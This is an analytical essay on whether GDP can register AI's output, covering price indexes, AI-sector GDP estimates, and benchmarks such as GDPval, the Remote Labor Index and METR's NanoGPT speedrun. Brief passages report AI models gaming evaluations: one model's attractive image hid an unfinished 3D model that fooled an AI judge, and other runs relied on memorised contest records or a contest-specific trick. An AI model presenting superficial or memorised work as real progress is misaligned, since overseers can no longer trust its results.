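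In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can't reduce wages unless the share of people employed in the intelligence sector falls, so a steady share would count against automation as the cause of falling wages. A falling share wouldn't prove that wages were about to drop, because automation might raise output enough to make up for it.

One could test the elasticity inside AI companies by greatly increasing the number of AI researchers while holding experiments constant. The 2.58 estimate would look more reliable if algorithms then improved much faster, and the estimate near zero would look more reliable if they barely improved. For the wider economy, the earliest test involves robots. Bayesian Investor expects them to outperform people by about 2030 at any physical job needed for growth, while Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some of those jobs for at least several decades.

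## Whether output statistics would register the gap

Even if AI and robots removed every bottleneck in production, official figures might not show how much more the economy produced. Real GDP combines different goods by weighting them by their prices, and a technology that multiplies the supply of one good a thousandfold also changes its price. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether GDP would show a large gap between machine and human output.

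### One economy, three growth figures

Suppose people in a small economy buy only reports and haircuts. They start by buying ten of each at $10 apiece, so they spend half of their $200 on each. AI then makes reports 1,000 times more plentiful and 1,000 times cheaper, while haircuts stay the same. People now buy 10,000 reports at one cent each and ten haircuts at $10 each, and they still spend $200.

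Statisticians measure the change in real output between two dates by valuing the goods from both dates at the same prices. The result depends on which date's prices they use.

| Method | Output before | Output after | Output multiplied by | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $200 | $100,100 | 500 | 2.7 |
| New prices | $100.10 | $200 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Fisher index | – | – | 32 | 1.5 |

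The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two results, 500 and 2, which is about 32. Total spending hasn't changed, so a 32-fold rise in real output means the average price fell 32-fold.

The calculation at old prices exaggerates the gain because it values today's goods at what they would have cost before AI, when nobody would have paid $100,000 for 10,000 reports. The calculation at new prices values the first ten reports at ten cents in total, although people once paid $100 for them. The Fisher index treats both dates alike, which makes it a reasonable compromise, but other averages are possible and no single one is correct.

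The Fisher figure is exact for people who always split their spending equally between the two goods. They would be as happy with 10,000 reports and ten haircuts as with 316 of each, which is 32 times what they started with. Other people might soon tire of reports and take 10,000 only if the price fell a million-fold, to a thousandth of a cent. Reports would then account for only 0.1% of their spending, and a Fisher index that compares the start with the end would give a 22-fold rise. If the statistician instead updates the prices continuously, and the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is 0.5, output only doubles.

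### What chaining fixes

A chained index uses regularly updated prices. It compares each period with the one before and multiplies the results. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, adopted chaining in 1996. It had previously used the prices of a single base year, and the fall in computer prices had made its growth estimates very sensitive to which year it chose.

Chaining narrows the range of possible answers. If reports become 1,000 times more plentiful in ten equal yearly steps, with spending still equally divided, a chained index gives a 57-fold rise using each year's starting prices and an 18-fold rise using its closing prices, compared with 500-fold and 2-fold without chaining. The Fisher index remains at 32.

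The best-known complaint about GDP among AI researchers comes from John Wentworth's essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). Wentworth argues that real GDP growth mostly tracks goods that technology hasn't transformed, because transformed goods become cheap and count for less in the total. His *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024) uses electronics as an example. At 1984 prices, output has grown by several orders of magnitude since 1984, and nearly all of that growth came from electronics. At 2024 prices, the electronics of the 1980s and 1990s were worth almost nothing, so they added almost nothing to growth.

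Chaining avoids both extremes, because electronics count heavily in the years when people spend a lot on them. Wentworth's complaint still applies when spending on a good collapses, as with the buyers who tire of reports. But a commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argued that a low weight is appropriate. Transistors helped plan moon missions in the 1960s, while an extra one today may only help someone watch videos. This is a good defence of GDP as a guide to what people value, but not as a measure of how much more machines can do.

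### The route matters as well as the destination

Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that better measurement can't remove the remaining problem. He points out that a chained index is guaranteed to be consistent only if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy more of everything in the same proportions. But the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food, so real GDP can depend on the route an economy took as well as on what it now produces.

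In his example, an economy makes only food, and its output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year once established. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Over 50 years, 5% growth multiplies GDP by 11.5, while 1% growth multiplies it by 1.6. Yet the people with music have just as much food as they would have had without it. If the quartets later disappeared, this economy would have the same goods as one that never had music, but a lower recorded GDP.

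Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries in the same year, or one country in different decades. He doubts that it is a good guide when comparing possible futures, which is how AI forecasters use it. A future with many more kinds of goods might be better and still have slower growth, because researchers would divide their efforts among more products and producers of new goods might take time to expand. *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation* similarly concludes that even full automation need not speed up GDP growth once one allows for new goods. Trammell's examples show that this could happen, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

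### An index for the AI sector

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) apply a chained Fisher index to AI itself. They treat American AI as an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is the value of its AI services and newly trained models, minus its imports.

| American AI sector | 2023 | 2025 | Multiplied by | Orders of magnitude |
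|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | $37 billion | $219 billion | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Physical computing, in H100-equivalents | 1.09 million | 10.7 million | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| Real AI GDP, in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $31 trillion | 744 | 2.9 |

The last figure is larger than the GDP of the United States. But in 2025 dollars, AI GDP was only $251 billion, less than 1% of the American total. The difference comes almost entirely from the price index. Korinek and McKelvey followed the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price per token fell by 97% a year. After they adjusted for answers getting about 2.2 times longer each year, the annual fall was 94%, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI output as the year before. For training, they assumed that better algorithms tripled the value of each unit of computing every year.

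These adjustments treat equal benchmark performance as equal output, but Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark performance and economic value is uncertain. They also note that most AI output is an intermediate good, which firms use to make something else. When an insurer buys a better AI model, GDP rises only if the insurer produces more or better insurance. They calculate that American growth would have been at most two percentage points higher in 2024 and four in 2025, an upper bound that assumes all the quality gains were passed on to final goods.

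The amount missing from GDP is probably much smaller. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion (about half a percent of American GDP) to "true GDP" since 2022, most of which didn't appear in official figures. Korinek and McKelvey also accept earlier findings that mismeasurement of the internet was too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They think AI could be different because it may replace human labour, whereas earlier computers mostly assisted it.

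### The price of light

William Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) showed how far a price index can go wrong over two centuries. Ordinary indexes follow the prices of candles, lamps and fuel, but people want light, so Nordhaus calculated the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours, a physical quantity of light, from each technology.

The cost of 1,000 lumen-hours of light fell from about 40 cents in 1800 to about a tenth of a cent in 1992, without adjusting for inflation. A conventional index of lighting prices would have risen three- to fivefold over the same period, overstating the price of light by a factor of roughly 900 to 1,600. An average worker needed more than five hours to earn that much light in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

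The error in overall living standards was much smaller, because light is only one of the things people buy. By conventional measures, real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus guessed at the errors for other goods and estimated that real wages rose between 40-fold and 190-fold, which is 0.5 to 1.2 orders of magnitude more than the conventional figure.

Korinek and McKelvey's method resembles Nordhaus's, since they price the answers AI provides rather than the chips that produce them. But he could measure light in lumens, while they have to rely on benchmark scores.

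### Output without a usable price

New goods have no earlier price for an index to use. A statistician would have to estimate the price that would have been just high enough to stop anyone from buying the good. A new good usually enters the index after it goes on sale, so the index misses the gain from its arrival. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman, who found that leaving out mobile phones had inflated the official price index for American telecommunications by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

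AI could produce much larger gains of this kind. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* uses the example of a drug that would give everyone 100 years of perfect health and be made in automated factories running on cheap fusion power. It argues that the drug would add almost nothing to GDP, because competition would cut its price to the tiny cost of making it. Spending on the drug would indeed be small, but a chained index would record part of the gain if the price fell gradually from a high starting point.

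Free services raise a similar problem. If a family uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, spending on legal services falls by $500 although the family has the same document. The family now does the work itself, and GDP leaves it out, as it does home cooking and child care. Korinek and McKelvey's method does include free chatbots, because they estimate AI output from the computing used rather than sales.

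Statisticians value many government services at what they cost to provide, which is mostly wages. If a tax office replaces half its clerks with a cheap AI system and still processes every return, its measured output can fall. Some countries avoid this by counting the cases handled. National accounts also value much in-house research at cost, so if an AI company's models did the work of 1,000 scientists for the price of a few chips, the accounts might record little more than that price.

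GDP can also rise without people consuming any more, because it includes investment. Training new models accounts for $110 billion of Korinek and McKelvey's $251 billion. If AI companies put all of their output into building more computers and training better models, GDP could grow very quickly while households consumed no more than before. Net domestic product subtracts the wear on equipment, which matters for chips that last only a few years, but it still counts the additional computers as output.

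### GDP, revenue and the progress of AI

Some AI forecasters use economic growth to define how fast AI transforms the world. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested calling the change slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that GDP might accelerate only after the most important events. He was mainly concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

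Kokotajlo's argument is about timing, so even perfect price indexes wouldn't answer it. AI would have to become cheap and spread through many industries before it could accelerate world growth. A single system that cost a million dollars a day might be far too expensive to replace office workers, but could still become the real power behind a political faction. Governments might also keep their best AI for military use. As a precedent, he points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

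He admits that these scenarios aren't conclusive and that growth could accelerate first. Regulation could also hold growth back, as with the AI systems that read medical images. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives housing as another example. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a better indicator than GDP. Market value can rise before the products spread, but it reflects the profits investors expect, so strong competition could keep it low.

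Christiano later proposed tracking AI revenue. If AI transforms the economy gradually, he expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If the change is sudden, they might earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year beforehand, and he treated each of the six orders of magnitude in that range as equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion, which he expected in 2023, would rule out a third of the range and shift the odds towards gradual change by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, the factor would be three. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI services passed that mark in 2025.

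Steven Byrnes replied that believing in sudden change didn't commit him to this prediction. Translation alone was a $60 billion industry, and AI had been able to take some of that work for decades, so almost anyone would have expected AI revenue to reach $1 billion. Christiano answered that anyone who expects revenue to level off should say where, and why it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. Byrnes is right that the early milestones are weak evidence. Revenue in the trillions would be a better test, because it follows from far fewer views of AI.

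Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue. When an insurer builds its own AI system instead of renting one, no supplier records revenue, but the insurer still has to pay for computing. But neither revenue nor cost measures the amount of work. In the economy of reports and haircuts, spending on reports stays at $100 while the number of reports rises a thousandfold.

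Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, accepts GDP as the measure but criticizes economists' growth forecasts. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he considers AI that can do every task a person can, including physical work through robots. He argues that if such AI doubled the supply of labour every year, output would soon be doubling every year too. Yet economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected very rapid AI progress to add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

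Some people told Cunningham that their forecasts were moderate because such AI could either raise or lower GDP. He replied that they should then have given much wider ranges. Instead, assuming rapid AI progress raised even the low end of the forecasts. His criticism is fair, and the uncertainty about price indexes strengthens it, since forecasters who agreed on every quantity could still expect different growth figures.

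Measurement also weakens one of Cunningham's arguments. He says that even if people insist on human teachers and therapists, the output of everything else would still double each year. But if people spend 95% of their money on human services whose output never grows, and spending shares stay the same, that doubling raises a chained index by only 3.5% a year. Over a decade, the machines' output could rise about a thousandfold while GDP rose by about 40%.

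### Measures to use instead

Energy use measures the physical scale of an economy. It doesn't depend on tastes or prices, so it allows comparisons even with a distant machine civilization. But it misses efficiency gains. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, the AI sector's spending on power rose about fivefold from 2023 to 2025, while its physical computing rose almost tenfold and its real GDP 744-fold. Counting computing operations accounts for better chips but not for better algorithms.

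Willingness to pay measures how much people gain. The GDP-B project, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, asks people how much money they would accept to go without certain goods, including free ones. The wording of these questions can greatly change the answers. Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year and always spends half on reports and half on haircuts. They would pay at most about $48,400 a year to keep the thousandfold fall in the price of reports, since nobody can pay more than they have, but they would want about $1.5 million more a year to give it up. Trammell says such surveys can help with new and free goods but don't stop GDP from depending on the route an economy takes.

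Replacement cost is what it would cost to have humans do the same work, and it comes closest to measuring how many workers an AI system equals. If people charge $10 for a report, 10,000 reports have a replacement cost of $100,000, whatever the AI charges for them. This is the same as valuing the reports at old prices. It shows how much human labour the AI's output represents, but it can greatly overstate what that output is worth. Replacement cost also rises when wages rise, even if the AI produces no more, and it is undefined for a report that no human could write at any price.

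## What dollar-based tests of present systems show

Researchers can estimate replacement cost by giving AI systems work that people have already done for pay. They can also measure how much more firms produce when their staff use AI, and AI companies' sales show how much customers will pay for it. These measures differ by several orders of magnitude, sometimes for the same model.

### GDPval and the cost of checking

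*GDPval*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), compares AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. From these they chose the computer-based occupations with the largest total pay, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

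For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable styles and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

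OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. That result compares two models, so it doesn't update the 74% win rate against people.

GDPval also shows why a very cheap AI system may save little money. The average task took $361 of an expert's time at median wages, while GPT-5 did it for about 76 cents. GPT-5 was therefore 474 times cheaper, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. But someone has to find out whether its work is usable, which took experts 109 minutes on average and cost $86. When the work isn't good enough, the expert has to do the task after all. The average cost of trying the AI first is

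cost = AI's fee + check + (1 − w) × expert's cost

where w is the share of tasks on which the AI's work is good enough. For GPT-5, w was 0.39, so the cost was $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. That is only 1.18 times cheaper than hiring the expert from the start.

| Model | Win rate | Times cheaper, fee only | Times cheaper with one try, a check and redoing | Times cheaper when retrying until the work is good enough |
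|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The fee-only ratio ranks these models backwards. It makes GPT-4o look like the best value, even though a firm that used GPT-4o this way would spend more than one that used no AI.

Falling AI prices can't improve the result much either. If GPT-5 were free, the cost of one try would fall only from $307 to $306. A higher win rate would help more. A system that succeeded 74% of the time would cost about half as much as the expert, ignoring the AI's fee. But if having a person check each piece of work still cost $86, the expert would cost only 4.2 times as much as a free system that was always right, a difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude.

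Some of these assumptions understate GPT-5's advantage. People get faster at checking with practice, and they can tell the model what to fix. Firms also check their employees' work, though adding an $86 check of the expert's work raises GPT-5's advantage only from 1.18 to about 1.24. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is about one in 55 of all tasks. If a firm skipped the check and each such mistake cost it $20,000, the average loss would be about $366 a task, more than the expert's fee.

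### The Remote Labor Index

Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, basing them on real work, whereas *Remote Labor Index* uses projects that freelancers had already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of these through the freelance platform Upwork, paying an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The final 240 projects had originally cost $143,991 in total, with a mean of about $600 and a median of $200. They took 29 hours on average, which implies pay of about $21 an hour. GDPval's experts cost about $54 an hour, so an hour of saved labour is worth less than half as much in the Remote Labor Index.

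Each AI system gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The index leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimization.

The top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI, says that the top score doubles every three months. The scores so far fit that rate, but one more doubling would bring the top score to 83%, and a second would take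 it past the maximum of 100%.

The test conditions also improved. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticize its work. The usual budget had risen from $30 to $50 a project, with $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the test fairer, but they also mean that better models account for only part of the rise.

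Small differences between models may be due to chance, since a score near 41% on 240 projects has a margin of error of about six percentage points. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) reports that Fable 5's first published score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation. These limitations do not cast doubt on the overall rise since 2025.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that about 46% of the early systems' failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files (some had several faults). The systems did best on sound effects, logos, reports and finding data. They still struggle with projects whose files must match, such as drawings and a 3D model of the same house.

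Checking this work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. An evaluator had to open its 3D model to see that the model was crude and unfinished.

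Mazeika and colleagues also measure cost savings with "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if clients use the cheapest successful method for each one. Suppose an AI attempts ten $600 projects at $100 each and completes four. The four successes cost $400 and freelancers do the other six for $3,600, so autoflation is 33%. This leaves out the $600 spent on failed attempts. Including it reduces the saving to 23%, and adding the cost of checking all ten projects, at GDPval's average of $86 each, would reduce it to 9%.

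The AI's fee matters more here than in GDPval. If each attempt cost $5, the client in this example would save 25% after paying for failures and checks. Prices vary this much among leading systems. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra outscored Fable 5.2 on another test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task, though the two scores didn't cover exactly the same tasks.

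### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure for work that has no finished state, such as making a program faster. It is the budget at which an AI agent working alone produces as much improvement as people do for the same money. The agent produces more improvement than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent 142 hours on six improvements totaling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record. After correcting for the model's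 tendency to underestimate, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

The cost of a 1% gain has been fairly steady since early 2025, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line. The estimate leaves out research that contributors borrowed from others and the contributors' computing costs, which came to a few thousand dollars per contributor over many records. The agents' spending includes computing, which made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, so in this respect the comparison favours people.

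For the agents' curve, METR ran six models, each for up to five days and $10,000, with access to 32 H100s. The models started from the contest's 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Because times vary by chance, METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. In its summary, METR rounds the range for all six to $0 to $3,000. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, and cut the training time by about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and cut the time by about 1%.

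METR explains the crossing by comparing research to apple picking. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, while a person is slower but can reach higher branches. Doubling the agent's budget doesn't double the harvest, because the low apples are gone. In the speedrun, agents mostly adjusted existing settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. One human contributor spent about 20 hours exploring ideas, most of which failed, before finding one that worked.

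METR also calculated where the curves would cross if a 1% gain cost people $1,000 or $10,000. With the original crossing, these give three points on Opus 4.8's curve.

| Spending | Human gain at $2,500 per 1% | Opus 4.8's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| $3,300 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $14,400 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

With $120, the agent achieves 2.5 times as much as people would, but with $14,400 it achieves only a quarter as much. Runs were limited to $10,000, so the $14,400 comparison assumes that spending more would still barely improve the agent's results.

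The horizon in this calculation is uncertain because it depends heavily on the assumed human cost. Raising that cost from $1,000 to $10,000 moves Opus 4.8's horizon from $120 to $14,400, a factor of 120. At the lowest assumed cost, GPT-5.5 ranks slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The measured reduction in training time is more reliable than the horizon because it doesn't depend on the human estimate.

Some of that reduction wouldn't be useful to the contest. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but these produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but rejected a trick that froze part of the model just before it reached the target as too closely fitted to this contest.

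The horizon also overstates how much a buyer should spend on the agent. At the crossing, the agent and people have achieved the same total improvement, but the agent's progress has already slowed. A buyer would do better to switch to people earlier, as soon as the next dollar buys more improvement from them.

METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest, about 80 times the best agent's horizon, and concluded that agents working alone had contributed little to progress. The agents had a demanding starting point, because earlier contributors, including at least one AI, had already found many of the easy improvements. A model could also look better than it is if its developer had trained it on the contest. METR discarded earlier runs because the models seemed to have memorised later records. When it tested the models for knowledge of records after the 78th, it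 found none.

The horizon exists only if the agent's returns fall faster than people's. Suppose a future agent could keep producing 1% gains for $1,000 each, no matter how many it had already produced. It would be 2.5 times cheaper than people at every budget, so the curves would never cross and there would be no horizon. Researchers could then directly compare the cost of a 1% gain for the agent and for people. METR notes that if this held across all of AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

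### Output inside firms

The speedrun agents worked alone, but developers often use AI as an assistant, and the two together may do better than either alone. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that developers using AI produced 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. But a pull request can be anything from a corrected typo to a new product feature, so the count doesn't show how much more useful software they produced.

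Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% (0.4 orders of magnitude) but software releases by only 30% (0.1 orders of magnitude), according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Testing, approval and deciding what to build may be holding releases back. Some of the extra code may also have little value or reach customers later.

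Figures from AI companies show a similar difference between code and productivity. METR notes that Anthropic credited its Mythos model with an eightfold rise in merged lines of code, while a self-reported estimate of the productivity gain was about fourfold. METR's own research found a self-reported gain of about twofold. METR urges caution with all these figures, because people may misjudge how much faster they work, and lines of code are a poor measure of research.

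### Revenue on the scale of world output

AI companies' revenue gives a rough idea of AI's total economic output. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annual run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Together they come to about $135 billion a year, or 10^11.1 dollars, which is three orders of magnitude below world GDP. That equals the yearly output of about 4 million average workers.

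These figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year. Anthropic may release better figures as part of its stock-market debut, which was expected in November 2026 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But even a 50% error in the total would change it by only 0.2 to 0.3 orders of magnitude.

Revenue also includes what the companies pay suppliers for computing, electricity and other inputs, which value added excludes. Subtracting these payments would widen the gap, while including other AI companies and free services would narrow it. Korinek and McKelvey's $251 billion estimate for the American AI sector in 2025, which includes both kinds of adjustment, is 2.7 orders of magnitude below world GDP.

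### Why the results disagree

GPT-5 took three of these tests, so the variation in its results can't be due to differences between models. It won 39% of GDPval comparisons, completed 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects and made no lasting gain in the speedrun. The early limits on the Remote Labor Index probably lowered its score there, but the type of work seems to matter too. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, while Remote Labor Index projects require animations, 3D models and other media that AI systems handle less well.

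Task length is a less convincing explanation. GDPval win rates do fall as tasks get longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly as projects take people longer. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take experts about two hours. Its best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though GDPval's tasks are more than three times as long. In APEX-Agents, AI systems have to find what they need among irrelevant files, while in GDPval they are given the relevant ones. The designers of APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions and left out some of the context.

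Tests also differ in whether they give credit for unfinished work, which may save a person time but still has to be finished. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models earned 65% of the available points on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Even the newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

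The tests also measure different gaps.

| Measure | Gap | AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval win rate | Per copy | At least as good on 74% of tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Per copy | At least as good on 41.3% of projects |
| GDPval, GPT-5's fee only | Per dollar | 2.7 orders of magnitude ahead |
| GDPval, GPT-5 with checking and redoing | Per dollar | 0.1 to 0.2 ahead |
| Speedrun, Opus 4.8 with $120 | Per dollar | 0.4 ahead |
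| Speedrun, Opus 4.8 with $14,400 | Per dollar | 0.6 behind |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue against world GDP | In total | 2.9 behind |

The revenue figure measures realized output. It compares what customers pay for AI with everything the world produces, including goods and services no AI can supply. The developer studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they don't measure any of the three gaps.
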